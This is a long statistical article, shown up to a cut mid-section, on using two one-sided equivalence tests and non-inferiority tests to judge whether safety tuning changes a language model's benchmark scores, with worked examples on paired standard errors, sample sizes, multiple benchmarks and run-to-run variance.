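# Can equivalence tests show that safety training leaves a language model's capability unchanged?

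## The claim that safety training costs no capability, and the test that fits it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to answer questions and follow requests. Many also add reasoning training, which teaches the model to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Safety tuning is further training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. In the simplest case, the developer trains the model on harmful questions paired with refusals.

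Developers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked in a fixed way. GPQA, for example, has multiple-choice questions that require doctoral-level knowledge, and MATH500 has mathematics problems. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, and differences between scores are given in percentage points, so 78% is two points below 80%.

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the loss of general capability that safety tuning causes. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses the term more widely, counting extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes from the cost of developing the aligned model and from the delay before release. Only the performance tax is at issue here. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses "safety tax" for the gap between how often a model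 refuses sensitive questions and how often it refuses harmless ones (23.9% against 12.4% in its instruction-tuned models). That gap reflects willingness to answer, and a model could show it without having lost any capability.

Whether safety training must reduce capability is partly a matter of definition. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), safety tuning will "inevitably sacrifice model general performance", which assumes a loss before any measurement. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax so that it can be zero. It equals J(θ₀) − J(θ) if that difference is positive and zero otherwise, where J(θ₀) is the model's expected reasoning performance before safety tuning and J(θ) is its expected performance afterwards.

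The size of the tax matters commercially because customers can move to a competitor's less aligned model if safety training has weakened a capability they care about. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Its example is the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with more conservative safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. DALL·E 2 saw less adoption, though the products differed in other ways too. Users also want to know whether the safer version will still do the job. Developers therefore have good reason to say that safety training did not reduce capability, and many papers say so. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, trained models directly on written safety policies and reported preserved general capabilities. Sun and colleagues likewise report better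 safety "without compromising general reasoning capabilities".

### Which model is the comparison with?

Saying that a safety-tuned model is "as good as before" could mean comparing it with any of several related models. One is the raw pretrained model, which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses as its baseline. That comparison includes the effects of everything done after pretraining, including the instruction tuning that makes the model usable. Results for OpenAI's early InstructGPT therefore don't isolate the effect of safety training. It did worse than its pretrained parent on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, yet people on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

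A better reference model is the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) from just before the safety stage, because only this comparison isolates the effect of safety tuning. Many papers also compare their new method with other safety-tuned variants. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, compares models tuned on rewritten safety data with models tuned on the original data. That comparison can show which recipe reduces capability less, but not whether that recipe leaves capability unchanged.

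The choice of baseline can change whether safety training appears to reduce capability, as an experiment in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the instruction-tuned Qwen-32B-instruct, and trained it on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One version was trained on SafeChain, a set of refusals with long reasoning, and another on DirectRefusal, a set with short fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal. Average accuracy over three reasoning benchmarks was 40.76% for Qwen-32B-instruct, 63.40% for s1.1-32B before safety training, 56.31% after SafeChain and 32.49% after DirectRefusal. The SafeChain model therefore scored 15.6 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct and 23.8 points higher than the DirectRefusal model, but 7.1 points lower than s1.1-32B, the checkpoint it was trained from.

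Even the right checkpoint may already have had some safety training. The models that Wu and colleagues label "Base" are publicly released instruction-tuned models with no additional safety alignment. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a harmfulness score of only 2.24 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, before they trained it, so it presumably already had a good deal of refusal training. They therefore measured how further safety training affects capability. To avoid this problem, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) starts from Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to follow human intent but without explicit safety training. When a developer spreads safety training over several stages, there may be no single "before" checkpoint. *The Alignment Veto* finds that the excess of refusals in the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 model families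 grows with each successive stage of post-training.

A safety stage can also include training data unrelated to safety. Sun and colleagues mix mathematics and coding problems into theirs, partly to protect reasoning, so their before-and-after difference combines any loss from the safety data with any gain from the reasoning data. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.76% before the stage and 33.73% after it, but only 30.13% when they left the reasoning data out. A buyer needs the combined figure, but someone who wants the effect of the safety examples alone would also need to train the same checkpoint on only the reasoning problems, as a control. Sun and colleagues use a similar baseline in their mathematical analysis, defining the tax of a single training step relative to a reasoning-only step.

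### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When the comparison is the right one and the two scores are close, researchers usually run an ordinary significance test. The test assumes that the true difference is zero (the null hypothesis) unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. If it is above 0.05, researchers report that there was no significant difference, and readers take this to mean that the models are the same.

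A non-significant difference does not show that capability is unchanged, because a small or noisy study can produce the same result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a high p-value may mean there is no meaningful difference, or that the data were too few or too variable to reveal one. A careless evaluator would therefore find "no significant difference" more often than a careful one. This mistake is old and common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 (67%) claimed equivalence after a non-significant test for superiority.

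Requiring a sensitive study does not fix this problem. Drug researchers comparing two formulations of a medicine did so for years, accepting a non-significant result only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed the flaw in this rule in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). In one example, differences of up to 20 units are harmless and a study observes a difference of 10. If the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is 6, the drugs count as equivalent under the rule. If a more precise study observes the same difference with a standard error of 2, they do not, because the difference is now significant. The rule also lets through more errors than its users supposed. In a moderately sized study, with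 40 degrees of freedom, the chance of passing drugs that are not equivalent can reach 9.6%.

### Two one-sided tests

The remedy is to change the null hypothesis. Let Δ be the true score of the tuned model minus the true score of the reference model, and let m be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that the evaluator has declared, before seeing the data, to be too small to matter. The hypotheses are then

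H0: |Δ| ≥ m  (the models differ by at least the margin)

H1: |Δ| < m  (they differ by less).

The evaluator now starts by assuming that the models differ materially, and needs data to reject that assumption. The margin cannot be zero, because, as *Through the looking glass* notes, showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample.

H0 covers two situations, a loss of m or more (Δ ≤ −m) and a gain of m or more (Δ ≥ m). In Schuirmann's two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the evaluator tests each with an ordinary one-sided test and concludes equivalence only after rejecting both. The evaluator computes (d + m)/SE and (m − d)/SE, where d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. In a large sample, both must be at least 1.645, the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

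The evaluator can make the same decision with a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. Δ cannot be at or beyond both limits at once, so only one of the tests can reject a true hypothesis, and the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%.

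Four hypothetical results illustrate the two tests, using a margin of ±2 points. The ordinary test shows a difference if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, while two one-sided tests (TOST) show equivalence if the 90% interval lies within the margin.

| 90% interval for Δ | 95% interval for Δ | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to +0.6 | −0.9 to +0.7 | no | yes |
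| −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.7 to −0.3 | yes, lower | yes |
| −4.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to +3.7 | no | not shown |
| −3.4 to −1.0 | −3.6 to −0.8 | yes, lower | not shown |

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out these four combinations for psychologists. The second row tends to surprise people, because the tuned model is worse by about one point and the data are precise enough both to detect that loss and to rule out a loss of two points. Here d is −1.0 and SE is about 0.365, so the two statistics are 2.7 and 8.2, both well above 1.645. "Significantly lower" and "equivalent" are both correct, and a paper should report both. The third row is inconclusive. A paper that reported only the ordinary test would describe it in the same words as the first row, although the data remain compatible with a loss of four points.

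How far to trust an equivalence test depends on its type I error rate and its power. A type I error is concluding equivalence when the true difference is at least as large as the margin. Power is the probability of concluding equivalence when the models are in fact equivalent. TOST keeps the type I error rate at or below the chosen level however imprecise the study is, but an imprecise study has less power. Schuirmann works out a case in which the standard error is a quarter of the full width of the equivalence interval, which would be one point for a margin of ±2 points. Even if the two models were exactly equal, the test would conclude equivalence slightly less than 25% of the time. With half that standard error, which would take more benchmark questions, the figure is about 98% by the usual normal approximation. A failed equivalence test therefore doesn't prove that there is a safety tax,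 just as a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the models are the same.

The 5% guarantee depends on fixing the margin m in advance. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme case in which an analyst computes a 90% interval of −0.2 to 0.5 and then announces a margin of 0.51. An analyst who sets margins this way will always claim equivalence, whatever the true difference. Describing a result with a loose adjective allows much the same thing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which concerns adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining, reports an average benchmark loss of 2 to 4 points and calls it a "minimal safety tax". The loss may be minimal, but a 3-point loss could not have been called "equivalent" under a preset margin of ±2 points, though it might have been under one of ±5. Medicine has more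 experience with justifying the choice of margin.

Researchers have begun applying TOST to language models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses it on models that have been shrunk to make them cheaper to run, and recommends the same reporting for any two models similar enough to be worth comparing. A safety-tuned model and its reference checkpoint fit that description, and their scores have the same form, so the test needs no change.

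### "Has not degraded" and "matches"

Often a developer wants to claim only that the model did not get worse, and then one of the two tests is enough. This non-inferiority test has the null hypothesis Δ ≤ −m. Rejecting it rules out a loss as large as the margin but allows a gain of any size. With a margin of two points, an interval from −0.5 to +2.6 would pass this test but fail TOST. The non-inferiority test also needs fewer observations for the same power, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out. At the 5% level, it uses the lower end of the same 90% interval. The European drug regulator, EMA, is stricter and requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above −m, which amounts to a 2.5% level.

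The wording of the claim determines whether it needs a non-inferiority test or an equivalence test (TOST). "Safety tuning has not degraded the model" and "preserves its capabilities" are non-inferiority claims, normally the relevant kind for deciding whether to ship the safer model. "Matches", "is unchanged" and "performs the same as" are two-sided claims and need TOST. The upper bound matters because a researcher who wants to use the tuned model as a stand-in for its reference would be misled by a gain as much as by a loss. An unexpected gain may also be a sign that something besides safety changed between the two checkpoints.

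*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) follows this practice in a comparison unrelated to safety. It used 635 paired items and a margin of ±5 points, set in advance. One model setup was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Equivalence to Opus 4.6 held only at ±7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" there rather than a match.

### What one average can hide

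TOST on a single number supports a claim only about that number. In the results of Sun and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over five general benchmarks fell by only 0.7 points, from 65.50 to 64.82, but its score on one of them, LiveCodeBench, fell by 6.0. Their 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.5 points on average but lost 3.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of this will be noise (the LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 166 problems, which would make the drop ten problems net), but the averages don't show how much. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a starker example, comparing models' accuracy on puzzles in English and in Korean. On directly translated puzzles, the two languages were equivalent within a margin of ±10 points set in advance. That equivalence did not carry over to a cipher puzzle adapted to the Korean script, on which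 one model did 68.7 points worse than on the English version.

Separate tests for separate benchmarks deal with differences of that sort, but not with differences that vary along a scale. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning capability falls as the amount of ordinary safety data rises, so a result at one amount need not hold at another. The difference may also vary with the length of reasoning allowed before an answer. A tuned model might beat its reference by three points when both must answer briefly and trail it by three when both may think at length. Averaged evenly over the two conditions, the difference is zero, and with enough questions TOST would correctly declare the averages equivalent, even though the tuned model would be three points worse for people who use it on long problems. To catch this, the evaluator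 has to plot each model's score along the scale and show that the gap between the two curves stays within the margin over the whole range. Because the true shape of those curves is not known beforehand, biostatisticians have developed a version of the test that averages over several candidate shapes.

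## What the mathematics says about testing on benchmark questions

Every point on such a curve is a benchmark score, so we first need to know how precisely a benchmark can measure the difference between two models. That precision depends on the number of questions and how often the models disagree on them, but surprisingly little on how hard the questions are.

### The paired standard error

Suppose the reference model and the tuned model each answer the same n questions once, and every answer is either right or wrong. A question is "lost" if only the reference model gets it right and "gained" if only the tuned model does.

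| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned right** | both right | gained |
| **Tuned wrong** | lost | both wrong |

Each lost question has the value −1, each gained question +1 and every other question 0. The average of these values is d, the observed difference between the scores. If p_L and p_G are the probabilities of losing and gaining a randomly chosen question, the true difference is Δ = p_G − p_L. The discordance, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other wrong, is p_d = p_L + p_G.

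The variance of a quantity is the expected value of its square minus the square of its expected value. Here the square is 1 for a discordant question and 0 for any other, so its expected value is p_d, and the variance for one question is p_d − Δ². For the average over n independent questions,

SE = √((p_d − Δ²) / n).

In practice Δ² hardly affects the variance. With a discordance of 10% and a loss of two points, p_d is 0.1 and Δ² is 0.0004. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the same variance for comparisons between a model and a version modified to run more efficiently.

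The formula does not include the models' accuracy. Two models that score around 30% and two that score around 80% have the same standard error if they disagree on the same share of questions, so difficulty matters only through p_d. Very easy questions limit p_d, since models that score 98% and 99% can disagree on at most 3% of them. Wang (2025) also found, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. For two models at about 80%, that would mean a discordance of about 16%. A model and a tuned copy of it should usually disagree less than that, but the evaluator has to count the disagreements to know.

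The common alternative is to treat the two scores as independent samples, which gives

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This would be right if each model had answered its own set of questions. It is like comparing a student who took this year's exam with one who took last year's, when part of the gap may come from one exam being easier. Two models that answer the same questions face the same easy ones and the same hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing lowers the variance whenever the models tend to find the same questions hard. With an accuracy of about 50% and a discordance of about 10%, Kübler and colleagues calculate, the independent formula makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. An evaluator who uses it will rarely claim equivalence wrongly, but will often fail to show an equivalence that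 the data could have supported.

Two published scores are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. Scores of 80% and 79% are compatible with any discordance from 1% to 41%, so the standard error on 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.0 points. To check a claim of equivalence, a reader therefore needs the result for each question, or at least the numbers of questions lost and gained.

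### A worked example

On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the reference model scores 80% and the tuned model 79%. The tuned model gets 45 questions wrong that the reference model got right, and 35 right that the reference model got wrong, so d is −1.0 point and the discordance is 8%. The standard error is √((0.08 − 0.0001)/1,000), or 0.894 points, and the 90% confidence interval is −1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.894, or about −2.5 to +0.5 points.

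If the evaluator declared a margin of ±2 points in advance, the test does not show equivalence, because the interval extends below −2. The two statistics are (−1.0 + 2)/0.894 = 1.12 and (2 + 1.0)/0.894 = 3.36. The data easily rule out a gain of two points but not a loss of two points, because 1.12 is below the critical value of 1.645. For the same reason, they do not establish the weaker claim that the model has not become worse by two points. If the evaluator had treated the scores as independent samples, the standard error would have been 1.81 points and the interval about −4.0 to +2.0, twice as wide.

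The difference is not statistically significant either, since the 95% interval, about −2.8 to +0.8, includes zero. The evaluation was too small to establish either a difference or equivalence. Even if the two models had exactly the same true accuracy, an equivalence test of this size would pass only about 45% of the time.

### McNemar's test and degradation

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant questions, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models have equal accuracy, a discordant question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the worked example, the statistic is 10²/80 = 1.25, with a p-value of about 0.26.

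Kübler and colleagues adapt this test to check whether a modified model has become worse. They count the losses among the b + c discordant questions and calculate the exact probability that a fair coin tossed b + c times would give at least that many heads. For 45 losses out of 80, this probability is about 0.16, so their test would not flag the hypothetical model. Because they are interested only in losses, they use a one-sided test, which is more sensitive to losses than a two-sided one.

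Kübler and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate, so their test can detect degradation but cannot establish equivalence. They acknowledge that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy. An evaluator cannot turn the coin-toss calculation into an equivalence test just by changing the null hypothesis to a two-point loss. A true difference of zero means a fair coin at any discordance, but a two-point loss means 60% heads if the discordance is 10% and 70% heads if it is 5%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the discordance as well, which is why the equivalence test uses the difference and its standard error.

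Kübler and colleagues publish enough data for an equivalence test. They ran several versions of Llama models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total (20,282 for the larger model, for which they left out the mathematics questions). Most of the versions are quantized, which means they store or process numbers with fewer bits. The first three columns of figures in the table below are theirs. The 90% intervals and the verdicts are calculated from those figures, with a margin of ±1 point chosen only as an illustration.

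| Version | Difference (SE), points | Discordance | p for degradation | 90% interval | Within ±1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same model run again | +0.02 (0.07) | 1.3% | 0.63 | −0.10 to +0.14 | yes |
| 8B, FP8 | +0.04 (0.19) | 8.7% | 0.60 | −0.27 to +0.35 | yes |
| 70B, w8a8 | −0.61 (0.14) | 4.2% | 0.00001 | −0.84 to −0.38 | yes |
| 8B, KV-FP8 | −0.79 (0.19) | 9.0% | 0.00002 | −1.10 to −0.48 | not shown |

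The 70-billion-parameter w8a8 model is statistically significantly worse than its original, yet equivalent to it within one point. The FP8 and KV-FP8 versions of the 8-billion-parameter model have about the same discordance with the original, but only KV-FP8 lost accuracy; the FP8 version's gains and losses cancel out. High discordance therefore makes the difference harder to measure but is not evidence of a loss.

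Choi and colleagues also found significant differences within the margin when they repeated their comparison of English and Korean puzzles on 900 matched pairs per model. All 12 models passed a paired TOST at ±10 points, but McNemar's test detected differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

The formula for the standard error also gives the number of questions. Suppose first that the true difference is zero. TOST passes when the observed difference is closer to zero than m − 1.645·SE, since only then does the whole 90% interval lie inside the margin. The observed difference divided by SE follows approximately a standard normal distribution, so the power is

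power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. (If m/SE is less than 1.645, the interval is too wide to fit and the power is zero.) For a power of 80%, Φ has to equal 0.9, because chance can push the observed difference too far in either direction and each direction may account for only 10% of failures. That requires m/SE = 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926. Putting in SE = √(p_d/n) and solving for n gives

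n ≈ 8.56 · p_d / m²,

with p_d and m as fractions, so that two points is 0.02. The following numbers of questions give 80% power when the models are in fact equally accurate.

| Margin | Discordance 5% | Discordance 10% | Discordance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 17,128 | 34,256 | 68,511 |
| ±1 point | 4,282 | 8,564 | 17,128 |
| ±2 points | 1,071 | 2,141 | 4,282 |
| ±5 points | 172 | 343 | 686 |

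Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. Many popular benchmarks are too small for the margins people would like to use. With a discordance of 10%, MATH500's 500 questions give 80% power only for margins of about ±4.1 points or wider, and HumanEval's 164 programming problems only for margins of about ±7.2 points or wider.

Singh arrives at smaller numbers. He requires (1.645 + 0.842)²·p_d/m² questions, or 6.18·p_d/m², where 0.842 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 20% of the time. He explains in Appendix E.1 why 1.645 is correct for the two one-sided tests (TOST), but he does not split the 20% risk of failure between the two directions. With 6.18·p_d/m² questions, a one-sided non-inferiority test has 80% power, but TOST has only 2Φ(0.842) − 1, or about 60%. The standard formula in Lakens splits the risk when the true difference is zero, as does Shieh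 (2016) in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*.

The correction multiplies Singh's TOST figures by 1.385. For MMLU, where he found a typical discordance of 14.0% between compressed models and their originals, the number of questions needed to test equivalence within ±2 points rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. For GPQA, where typical discordance was 4.8%, it rises from 749 to about 1,040. The correction is the same for every benchmark, so his main point still holds. GPQA is harder than MMLU, with a typical accuracy of 37% against 49%, but needs only about a third as many questions.

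The correction reverses one of Singh's remarks, that detecting a difference of a given size takes more questions than certifying equivalence within a margin of that size. Detecting a difference of m with 80% power in an ordinary two-sided test takes about 7.85·p_d/m² questions, and 7.85 is larger than the original constant of 6.18 but smaller than the corrected 8.56. Lakens likewise says that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary ones. To show only that the tuned model is no worse, 6.18 is correct at the 5% level, so 2,164 MMLU questions would be enough. At the stricter 2.5% level, the constant is 7.85.

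Singh's discordances come from compression, and he warns against applying them to methods outside his collection. Safety tuning trains the model on new examples, so it could well change more answers than compression does. An evaluator should therefore measure the discordance on a pilot sample of questions, using a similar pair of models, and should use ready-made sample-size calculators with care. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows that three common tools and formulas lead to half the correct number of questions if the user multiplies their answer for independent groups by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. In his example of a test to detect a difference, this shortcut gives 515 questions, while the correct answer is 1,028.

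*Why a zero difference is the easy case.* If safety tuning really costs a little, less room remains between the true difference and the margin. The general formula is

power = Φ((m − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1.

With a margin of ±2 points and a discordance of 10%, an equivalence test needs 2,141 questions for 80% power if the true loss is zero. It needs about 2,790 if the true loss is half a point, about 6,180 if it is one point and about 24,700 if it is 1.5 points. If the true loss is two points, no number of questions is enough, because the null hypothesis is then true and the model should pass the test at most 5% of the time. In the worked example, the evaluator used 1,000 questions and observed a loss of one point. If that were the true loss, the evaluator would have needed about 4,940 questions for 80% power.

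A common shortcut for this case, n ≈ 6.18·p_d/(m − |Δ|)², works well when the true difference is a sizeable part of the margin, but it gives too few questions when the difference is very close to zero. For a true loss of 0.1 points, it gives about 1,710 questions, which is fewer than are needed when there is no loss. Shieh uses it only as a starting point for a computer search that finds the exact number.

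*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested language models on the American law school admission test, used sample size to decide where to run TOST. It ran TOST with a margin of ±2 points on a collection of 1,037 questions, but not on the separate official test, because its 77 questions were too few for that margin. By the formula above, even 1,037 questions give 80% power only if the discordance is below about 4.8%. Two models with nearly perfect scores could have discordance that low, but this shouldn't be assumed.

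Even complete agreement on 77 questions would not have ruled out a two-point loss. The standard error formula would give zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, but the normal approximation behind these results fails when there are few discordant questions. An exact calculation shows that if the true probability of losing a question were 3.8%, a test of 77 questions would still show no losses 5% of the time. Ruling out a two-point loss at that 5% level takes at least 149 questions with no losses.

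### Several benchmarks

Developers usually make claims about a whole set of benchmarks. Suppose the claim is that the tuned model is equivalent to the reference on each of ten benchmarks. The evaluator runs TOST on each at the 5% level and makes the claim only if all ten pass. The statisticians Roger Berger and Jason Hsu explained in 1996 that this procedure needs no correction for running several tests. The claim is false if the true difference reaches the margin on even one benchmark. The evaluator would then make the false claim only if that benchmark passed by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other nine to pass can only lower the risk.

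Requiring every benchmark to pass reduces power. When the benchmarks contain different questions, their sampling errors are independent, so even if safety tuning had no effect, ten tests with 80% power each would all pass only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each test needs about 97.8% power. This raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 8.56 to about 15.5. At a margin of ±2 points and a discordance of 10%, each benchmark then needs about 3,870 questions instead of 2,141.

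The rule applies only to the claim that every benchmark passes. If the evaluator instead reports equivalence on whichever benchmarks pass, the chance of a false claim can grow with the number of benchmarks. If the true loss equals the margin on all ten, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. Choi and colleagues wanted to make a separate claim about each of their 12 models, so they adjusted the p-values with Holm's method, which limits the chance of making any false claim across the set.

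Averaging the benchmarks avoids the loss of power but can hide a decline on one of them, as in the results of Sun and colleagues. With ten benchmarks of 500 questions each and a discordance of 10%, the standard error is 1.4 points on each benchmark and 0.45 points on their average. If nothing has changed, the average will pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points more than 99% of the time. It will also very probably pass if the model loses six points on one benchmark and none on the others, because the average falls by only 0.6 points.

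Kübler and colleagues found what may be a real case. They combine benchmarks in three ways when they test for degradation:

- The pooled test adds up the lost and gained questions from all benchmarks, so that large benchmarks count for more.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its standard error and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce a drop that large somewhere in the set.
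- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values of all the benchmarks into one.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights, the pooled score fell by 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.13. The pooled test detected no degradation (p = 0.21), and the same figures show equivalence within ±0.5 points. But the max-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013, which suggests a loss on at least one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues tested many versions, however, so a few low p-values will arise by chance.

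An evaluator can compromise by setting a narrow margin for the average and a wider one for each benchmark, and requiring every test to pass. Berger and Hsu's argument applies here too, so the evaluator need not correct for multiple testing. The wider margins keep the number of questions manageable while still ruling out a large loss on one benchmark hidden by gains on others.

### Related questions and repeated answers

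The calculations so far treat the questions as independent draws from a large population of similar questions, an assumption Miller states explicitly. It is needed because a developer wants to know whether the model is still good at mathematics, and the 500 problems on a particular test are only a sample of what users might ask. If only those problems mattered and each model always gave the same answer to a given problem, the observed difference would be the true difference and, as Kotawala notes, there would be nothing to test.

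Many benchmarks have questions that come in related groups. A reading test may have ten questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may have translations of the same problem. If safety tuning makes the model misread the passage, it can lose several questions at once, so ten questions about one passage contain less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller's clustered standard error takes this into account. The evaluator subtracts the overall average d from each question's difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and then takes the square root of the sum of the squares and divides by n:

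SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_groups ( Σ_questions in group (d_i − d) )² ).

If related questions tend to change together, the group totals are large and the standard error rises. With groups of equal size k and a correlation of r between the differences within a group, the variance is about 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as for independent questions. For groups of ten, a correlation of only 0.1 almost doubles the variance, so the test needs almost twice as many questions. The evaluator can get a similar correction by resampling whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

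Ignoring the groups makes the interval too narrow, so some models pass the equivalence test when they should not. If the calculated standard error is half its true size, a model with a true loss equal to the margin can pass about 21% of the time instead of 5%. Ignoring the groups is therefore more dangerous in an equivalence test than using the independent formula, which usually makes the interval too wide, so that too few models pass.

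Another source of variation is the models' own randomness. A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Even two copies of one model will then disagree on some questions. Let x_A and x_B be the two models' probabilities of answering a given question correctly. Following Miller, the variance of the observed difference when each model answers every question K times is

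Var(d) = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n.

Here ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of the two models' answers to a fixed question. Wang calls the variance from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variance from random answers "prediction noise". With one answer per question, the three terms add up to p_d − Δ², so the discordance already includes all of them and the earlier formulas need no change.

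Asking each question several times helps if much of the discordance comes from randomness in the models' answers. Suppose the discordance is 10%, with ω² = 0.02 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 0.04. With one answer per question, TOST needs 2,141 questions for a margin of ±2 points. With four answers per question it needs about 860, and with unlimited answers about 430, because repetition cannot reduce ω². Wang finds that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the variance when two models answer the same questions, which suggests that repeated answers are often worth collecting, although they cannot fully replace new questions.

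The evaluator has to average the K answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the n averages. Counting 4 × 500 answers as 2,000 independent questions would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason as with related questions. Removing the randomness by making each model always choose its most probable word is also unwise because, as Miller points out, this can change the score itself and increase the variation between questions. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions, the variance becomes three times the smallest that repeated answers could have reached.

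### One checkpoint or a training recipe

So far the equivalence claim has been about one particular tuned checkpoint, which is what a developer needs before releasing it. A researcher who proposes a new safety-tuning method usually also wants to claim that the method preserves capability when other people use it. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so using the same method twice gives two different checkpoints, and one may have lost more capability than the other.

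In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model from the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 versions of BERT, an earlier language model, with the same procedure but different random starting points and orders of training data. To measure uncertainty about the procedure, they repeatedly resampled the training runs and, separately, the test questions, and recalculated the result each time. If researchers apply a further treatment to each version, they can pair each treated model with the untreated model it came from, just as they pair the questions.

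Applied to safety tuning, the same reasoning adds a term to the variance. Let τ² be the variance of the true difference Δ from one training run to another, and let R be the number of runs. If every run answers the same n questions, the variance of the average difference is roughly

Var(d) ≈ τ²/R + v/n,

where v is the variance per question that remains after averaging over the runs. More questions reduce only v/n. With a single run, τ²/R stays at its full size, and the evaluator cannot even estimate it, because one run contains no information about how much runs vary.

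A few runs can be enough, but two are usually too few. For example, a benchmark might be so large that v/n is negligible, and the runs' differences might have an observed standard deviation of one point. Because the evaluator has to estimate that spread from the runs, they must replace 1.645 with a larger value from the t-distribution. With two runs, the 90% interval extends 4.5 points either side of the average, so even an average difference of zero could not pass at ±2 points. With three runs it extends 1.7 points and with five runs about 0.95, so five runs would pass if the average difference were less than about one point.

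Even then, the claim covers only the recipe as applied to that reference model. If all the runs start from the same checkpoint, they don't show how the recipe would affect a larger model or one from another developer. A general claim would need several reference models, each compared with its own tuned versions. The evaluator would have to treat these models as a sample, just as they do the questions and the runs.

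## What simulations show about comparing curves of unknown shape

A test that compares whole curves also has to cover the points between those measured. Most of the statistical work on this problem comes from drug research, where researchers compare how two groups of patients respond to increasing doses. To check such a test, statisticians choose two curves whose true difference they know, simulate noisy data from them many times, and count how often its result is wrong.

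### The largest gap between two curves

Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the true average responses of two groups at dose x. The usual measure of how far apart the curves are is the largest gap anywhere in the range of doses,

d = max |m₁(x) − m₂(x)|.

With an equivalence margin ε, the hypotheses are

H0: d ≥ ε  (the curves are at least ε apart somewhere)

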